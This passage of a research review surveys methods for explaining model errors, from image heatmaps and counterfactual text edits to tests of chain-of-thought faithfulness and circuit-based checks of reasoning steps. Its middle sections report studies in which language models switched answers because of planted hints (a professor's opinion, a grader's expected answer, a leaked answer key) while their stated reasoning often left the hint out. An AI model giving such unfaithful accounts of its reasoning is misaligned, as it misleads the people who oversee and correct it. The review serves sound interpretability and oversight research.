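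Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a poor explanation of a wrong answer may alert the user to the error, while a convincing one may persuade her to accept the answer. A convincing explanation doesn't pose this risk to a developer who knows that the answer is wrong, and it may show her how the model made the mistake.

### The same heatmap for a dog and a flute

Heatmaps fail to warn users partly because they show which parts of an image a model used as evidence, but not how it used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this with two heatmaps of a photo of a Siberian husky. One marks the evidence that the photo shows a husky and the other marks the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, yet the two look essentially the same. Because heatmaps tend to highlight edges, the maps for many classes can look alike.

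Rudin criticizes researchers who demonstrate an explanation method only on the correct label. A heatmap for "husky" that marks the dog makes both the method and the model look good, but the map could look the same if the model were always wrong.

A heatmap for the correct label explains the model's prediction only when that prediction is right. When the model calls the husky a flute, the heatmap for "husky" explains an answer it didn't give, and the evidence for "flute" isn't shown. Some studies, such as the benchmark of COVID-19 classifiers, instead show only correct predictions, which leaves out the errors altogether.

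A developer can avoid the problem by comparing the heatmaps for the predicted class and the true class. An error gives her an obvious pair to compare, while for a correct prediction she has to choose an alternative, such as the model's second choice. If the two maps match, this method can't explain why the model predicted one class rather than the other.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that heatmaps for different classes are especially hard to tell apart when the model is wrong. They asked people which of four heatmaps belonged to the class the model had predicted. With BagNet, the right answer is the map with the strongest total evidence. On bird photos, people chose correctly in 50.4% of cases when the model's prediction was correct but only 30.0% when it was wrong.

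Narrow margins could explain the difference. BagNet's margin is the difference between the totals of the two leading maps, so if two classes nearly tie, their maps contain almost equal amounts of evidence. A small change could then overturn the prediction, but a person would struggle to see why one class won. This would count against the bridge claim, because the same narrow margin would make an error easier to overturn and its heatmap harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues don't report margins, so this explanation is a conjecture.

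### When the explanation is partly wrong

Even an attentive reader learns little from an explanation that points to the wrong part of the input. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve rose and fell at random, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look.

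The researchers varied how much of the highlighted stretch overlapped with the stretch that mattered. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | Named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

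Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, but not meaningfully different between 70% and 55%. The result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and 11 of those 23 could not name the rule.

People judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap, although their predictions were hardly better than chance. This is a reason for caution about Cai and colleagues' finding, which rests on ratings.

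The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't compare errors with correct predictions. It still matters for the claim that explanations of errors reveal more, because Amara and colleagues found that explanation methods for graph networks generally did worse on wrong predictions. If other methods also point to the wrong evidence more often when the model is wrong, developers who study errors will be using the explanations that people learn least from.

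When an AI is always right, it is also harder to see the difference between an explanation that accurately describes the model and one that is correct about the world. This difference matters most for errors. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf because of the snow, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow, which accurately describes the classifier's reasoning but not the animal. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of its explanations separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning that an explanation faithfully shows. If the researchers also told half of the participants which predictions were wrong, the same experiment could compare people in a developer's position, who know about the errors, with people in a user's position, who don't.

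## Language models: misleading hints and faulty reasoning steps

Counterfactual explanations are more practical for language models than for image classifiers, because a developer can usually read an edit to a text, while the smallest effective change to an image is often invisible. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) describes a method that rewrites parts of a text until a model gives a chosen alternative answer. MiCE hides the words that most affect the model's output, and a second language model fills the gaps with words that suit the alternative. MiCE varies how many words it hides to find a small edit that produces the alternative answer.

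In one example from Ross and colleagues, a model answered a question about a short story in which George takes Mark up in his small plane once and does tricks in the air. Afterwards, a shaken Mark thanks him for "those two trips" and explains that this was his first trip and his last. Asked how often Mark went up, the model chose "twice" instead of "only once". When MiCE replaced "two trips" with "tricks", the model chose the right answer. The researchers suggest that a developer might then check whether the model struggles with non-literal language. But the model may simply have matched "two" with "twice", and the developer would need to test more edits to tell which explanation is right.

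MiCE also found a shortcut in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Changing the rating in one glowing review from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the model classify it as negative. To check whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, in which MiCE had changed no more than about one word in twenty. Ratings such as 4/10 and 10/10 were among the words it had replaced most disproportionately. The model classified 95.9% of reviews correctly, so it made roughly 200 errors on the 5,000. Even if all of these were among the 902, more than three-quarters of the edits would have overturned correct predictions. MiCE therefore revealed this shortcut mostly by explaining correct predictions, although it had found the earlier possible weakness by explaining an error.

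### Comparing answers with and without a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an explanation of the answer, but it may not be faithful. To test this, researchers plant a misleading hint in the question, so that they know what misled the model. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 and, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), found that hints such as an answer attributed to an expert affected models' answers although the chains of thought never mentioned them.

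Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) contains an example that shows how the test works:

1. The researchers ask a question without a hint. Which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash? The model gives the right answer, the Mississippian.
2. They ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the Hohokam.
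3. If the model now chooses the Hohokam, they count the hint as the cause.
4. A second language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it says that the hint affected the answer.

In one chain of thought, the model wrote that the Mississippian seemed to fit best, but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it didn't mention the professor and stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. A developer who read only the second would conclude that the model had its facts wrong, although it had answered correctly a moment earlier.

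Small changes in wording and randomness in the models' output made them switch answers about 1% to 5% of the time, while the hints usually did so 10% to 30% of the time. Some of the switches attributed to weak hints would therefore have happened without them, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the chain of thought to mention.

The test also can't show whether errors are easier to overturn than correct predictions, because it includes only answers that change when the hint is present. Deleting the hint therefore overturns them all by design.

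### How often models mention the hint

Chua and Evans found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, mentioned the professor's influence far more often than ordinary models did. Three reasoning models mentioned it in 47%, 59% and 68% of switches, compared with 13% for the best ordinary model. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

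Chua and Evans suspect that training makes ordinary models leave out hints. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a program that scores whole responses, including the reasoning. When they used GPT-4o as the reward model, it strongly preferred responses that didn't mention the hint. A response that defers to a professor looks weaker than one that confidently argues for the wrong answer.

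In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, including some released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint only reordered the options. The other five added text, and they led models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Young used two methods to measure how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words, and three other models voted on the cases where it found none.

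| What the hint said | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
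| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two measures differ by 43 percentage points for the professor hint. The word search counts any chain of thought that includes what the professor believes, even if the model doesn't give that belief as a reason for its answer. In many chains of thought, the model probably mentions the professor and then argues for the professor's answer on other grounds.

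Overall, Sonnet judged that 69.7% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't do clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young thinks the difference may come from more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Differences this large are a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

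A simple word search found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in only 28.6% of final answers, which are often all that a user reads. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A developer who can read the reasoning may therefore find out what misled the model when a user who sees only the answer can't.

Except where an answer switched by chance, the comparison revealed the misleading input every time, while the models' own explanations omitted it in 3,115 cases, as judged by Sonnet. But the researchers had planted that input, so they knew what to remove. A developer facing an ordinary error has to guess which part of a long prompt caused it, or search for that part as MiCE and CoDy do.

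Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studies it in standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument. If the model says yes to both, at least one answer must be wrong, so a developer can detect an error without knowing the true answers, though not tell which answer is wrong.

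### Hints that point to the right answer

Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint detects the influence of misleading hints more often than that of helpful ones, even if the model relies on both equally. Without hints, DeepSeek-R1 answered 86.9% of Young's questions correctly. A hint that points to the right answer could change its answer on at most the other 13.1%, because it had already answered the rest correctly. A hint that points to a wrong answer could change nearly all of those correct answers.

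When a hint points to the same answer as the model's own working, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the hint. A developer can expose such reliance by replacing the helpful hint with a misleading one, much as the husky in snow exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow.

Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. According to Young, the model acknowledged harmful hints in its chain of thought 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this held generally, it would strongly support the claim that a model's explanations of its errors reveal more than its explanations of correct answers.

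Other results suggest that this doesn't hold generally. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that when the hint was an equation, models mentioned correct hints more than 80% of the time on two sets of mathematics problems, and the rate for incorrect hints was also high. On a set of logic problems, models mentioned hints presented as leaked answers only 1% to 3% of the time, although accuracy with these hints reached 87%. Hints presented as somebody's opinion led to lower accuracy, at most 77%, but models mentioned them 17% to 47% of the time. The form of a hint therefore seems to affect whether models mention it at least as much as its correctness does. A model has to include an equation in its working to use it, but it can copy a leaked answer directly.

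### What a missing mention means

Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To distinguish the two, its researchers generated many chains of thought for the same question and measured how often at least one in a group of k mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure rose to almost 90% in groups of 16 for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 50% for the other two models.

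A developer can use this by asking the same question several times, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads only one chain of thought. If each chain of thought had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but someone who read only one would still have an 87% chance of seeing no mention.

The opposite problem is an explanation that mentions too much. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions to test whether explanations mention the words that change a model's answer. An earlier version of this test counted only the words that had changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues instead measured the correlation between whether a word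 changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If explanations mention 80% of the words that mattered and 80% of those that didn't, the correlation is zero. Across 62 models, larger ones scored higher.

The same standard is useful for errors. If a model mentions the professor just as often when the professor has no effect on its answer, then a mention of the professor when it explains an error is no evidence of what caused the error. Young's acknowledgment rates cover only the cases where the hint changed the answer, so they can't rule this out.

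*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes finding where a hint takes effect by restarting the model from different points in its chain of thought and comparing the resulting answers. This can show whether the hint produced one plainly faulty step or a slight bias that built up over many steps.

Incomplete explanations can still be useful. In Hong and Roth's 2026 study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people and other language models predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions better after reading its explanations.

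### Asking a model what would change its answer

MiCE needs a second language model and many test runs to find an edit. It would take much less computation if the model being explained could produce the edit itself. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) prompted seven language models to edit an input so that their own answer would change.

The researchers chose tasks small enough to check completely. In one, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had each model make a prediction for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they could check whether a proposed edit would change the model's answer and find the smallest edit that would. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, used four features each.

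| | Asked for any edit | Asked for the smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the answer (income task) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that matched the smallest possible one (all tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models could choose any edit, they usually changed far too much. The reasoning model o3's edits changed its answer every time, but on house prices they overshot the smallest edit that would have worked by an average of 42% of the largest possible distance. When asked to edit a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 raised everything to the maximum in 46% of cases, giving the house 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an edit doesn't show the owner of a house just below the threshold how small a change would be enough to cross it.

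When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little to alter their answers. A developer who doesn't check would wrongly believe that a small change in age or education decides the prediction.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple reasons for the failures. Unstable predictions weren't the cause, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Measuring the size of an edit wasn't the main obstacle either, since o3 picked the closest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials and still failed at the task. A more likely reason is that the models didn't try to predict their own behavior. In 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never considered what it would answer after the edit, and it often wrote as if the prediction came from some other system. Telling the model to predict its own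 answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested a wider range of tasks. Success rates ranged from 42% to 99% on film reviews, depending on the model, and from 0% to 13% on school mathematics problems. In one of these problems, somebody puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total weight. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The right answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

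The success rate on the mathematics problems rose to between 17% and 86% when the models could still see the earlier conversation. They had presumably taken the requested number from the conversation instead of working it out. A developer therefore has to test a proposed edit in a fresh conversation.

Neither study's main results separate the answers that were right at first from those that were wrong, so they don't show whether models explain their errors better or worse than their correct answers. The question has no clear meaning for Mayne and colleagues' tasks, because their inputs are all the possible combinations of a few features, not records of real people or houses, and many have no true answer. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used datasets with recorded answers and could make the comparison, but they would have to choose the requested answers differently. They picked another label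 at random, so when a model is wrong and there are three labels, the requested answer is the right one only half the time. A developer who wants to know why a model missed the right answer needs an edit that leads to that answer every time.

The jelly bean example is relevant to the insight claim. The model's first answer was correct and by itself gave no reason to doubt the model's arithmetic. The failed explanation showed that the model couldn't solve a nearly identical problem.

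### Comparing the internal traces of right and wrong steps

Both the edits and the chains of thought are text. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked inside the model instead, to see whether its computation differs when it makes a mistake. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. They replace one block of neurons in each layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder. This is a substitute trained to give nearly the same output, but by way of 131,072 features of which at most 128 are active at once. People can often recognize what a feature responds to, such as multiplication.
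2. For each step in a chain of thought, they build an attribution graph at the step's last token (a word or part of a word). The graph connects the tokens the model has read, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. Each connection has a weight that estimates how strongly one influences the other.
3. They keep the part of the graph responsible for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%, and describe it by a list of numbers.
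4. They train an ordinary classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The numbers fall into three groups. The first describes the whole graph, including how many features are active and how certain the model is of the next token. The second describes the features, including how strongly they activate, how much they influence the output and which layers they are in. The third describes the connections, including how dense they are and how short the path is from the question to the output.

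Llama solved true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. For the first two tasks, a program also checked the steps, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those where the two judgments matched. They cut off each solution after its first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a correct sum that starts from a wrong number should count as right.

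The scores in the table show how often the method, given one wrong step and one correct step, rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many correct steps CRV flags when set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong steps | Best other method | CRV | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.2% | 59% | 76% | 79% |
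| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76% | 92% | 37% |
| Word problems | 6.6% | 63% | 70% | 80% |

CRV did better than every alternative, including methods that use the model's confidence, but it would still be an unreliable way to flag errors. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. CRV would catch 114 of these but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific instrument, partly because building a graph for every step takes so much computing.

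On arithmetic, the numbers that describe the features mattered most. Without them, the score fell from 92% to 88%, and CRV flagged 49% of correct steps instead of 37%. The score fell to 90% without the numbers for the whole graph and to 91% without those for the connections. No single group of numbers is essential, so the groups must contain much of the same information about errors.

When Zhao and colleagues plotted the steps by the numbers describing each one, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the much wider spread of correct ones. Many wrong steps therefore resemble correct ones, and the researchers call these near misses. Some correct steps lie in a region with no wrong steps. This may be partly because correct steps are at least 14 times as common in every dataset, so they would spread more widely even if both kinds followed the same pattern.

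The cluster shows that the method needs both correct and wrong steps, because an error is informative here through how it differs from similar successes. A developer who studied only wrong steps would find many features that correct steps share, and couldn't tell which ones were related to the error. Studying only correct steps wouldn't be enough either, since Tariq and Zia's check for bird photos, which flags predictions that look unlike earlier correct ones, would miss wrong steps that lie among the correct ones.

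### Do errors look alike across tasks?

Zhao and colleagues also trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others. These are its scores in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on true or false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 76 | 70 | 44 |
| Arithmetic | 62 | 92 | 57 |
| Word problems | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| All three | 65 | 91 | 71 |

The two expression tasks seem to share some error patterns, but training on either one transfers poorly to word problems. The scores of 44 and 46 are below chance, so patterns associated with errors in one task are slightly more often associated with correct steps in the other. Training on all three tasks works about as well as specialized training for arithmetic and word problems, but clearly worse for true-or-false expressions. What a developer learns from a model's errors on one task may therefore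 not apply to another.

The classifier may also be detecting difficult steps instead of mistakes. In one test, Zhao and colleagues built each graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step they wanted to judge. The score on word problems stayed at 70%, and on arithmetic it fell only from 92% to 86%. Much of the signal is therefore present before the mistake appears in the text. The model may already be heading for an error at that point, or the step may be of a kind it often gets wrong. CRV kept its advantage over the other methods at each length of arithmetic expression, which is evidence against the second explanation, but steps in expressions of equal length can still differ in difficulty. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same step would show which explanation is correct.

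### Correcting a step from the inside

A correlation between a graph's shape and errors doesn't show what causes them, so Zhao and colleagues tried to correct two errors by changing a single feature.

In the first case, the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 when it should first have added the remaining 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication as wrong, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to that point and set the feature to zero. This time the model added 14 and 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get the right answer, 147.

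The second error was the reverse of the first. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41 but then treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and got −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These are counterfactual explanations of errors that change the model's internal state instead of its input. They reveal more than deleting a word would, because they show which operations the model confused. But understanding the error also required knowing the correct order of the steps. Multiplication was wrong in the second step of the first problem but needed in the third, so the researchers could tell only from that order that the feature was active too early, not faulty in itself.

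Zhao and colleagues describe their two successes as a proof of concept. They don't report how many errors this method fails to correct, or whether changing one feature would overturn a correct step just as easily. Testing the latter would directly check, inside a language model, the claim that errors are easier to overturn. All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

More recently, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reasoning itself easier to check. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, they train language models to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that a computer can run. Running the graph produces the final answer, so the written steps determine it. If the answer is wrong, the graph must contain a mistake, and a developer can look for it node by node. The graph doesn't show why the model wrote the faulty node, a question that Zhao and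 colleagues address with internal traces.
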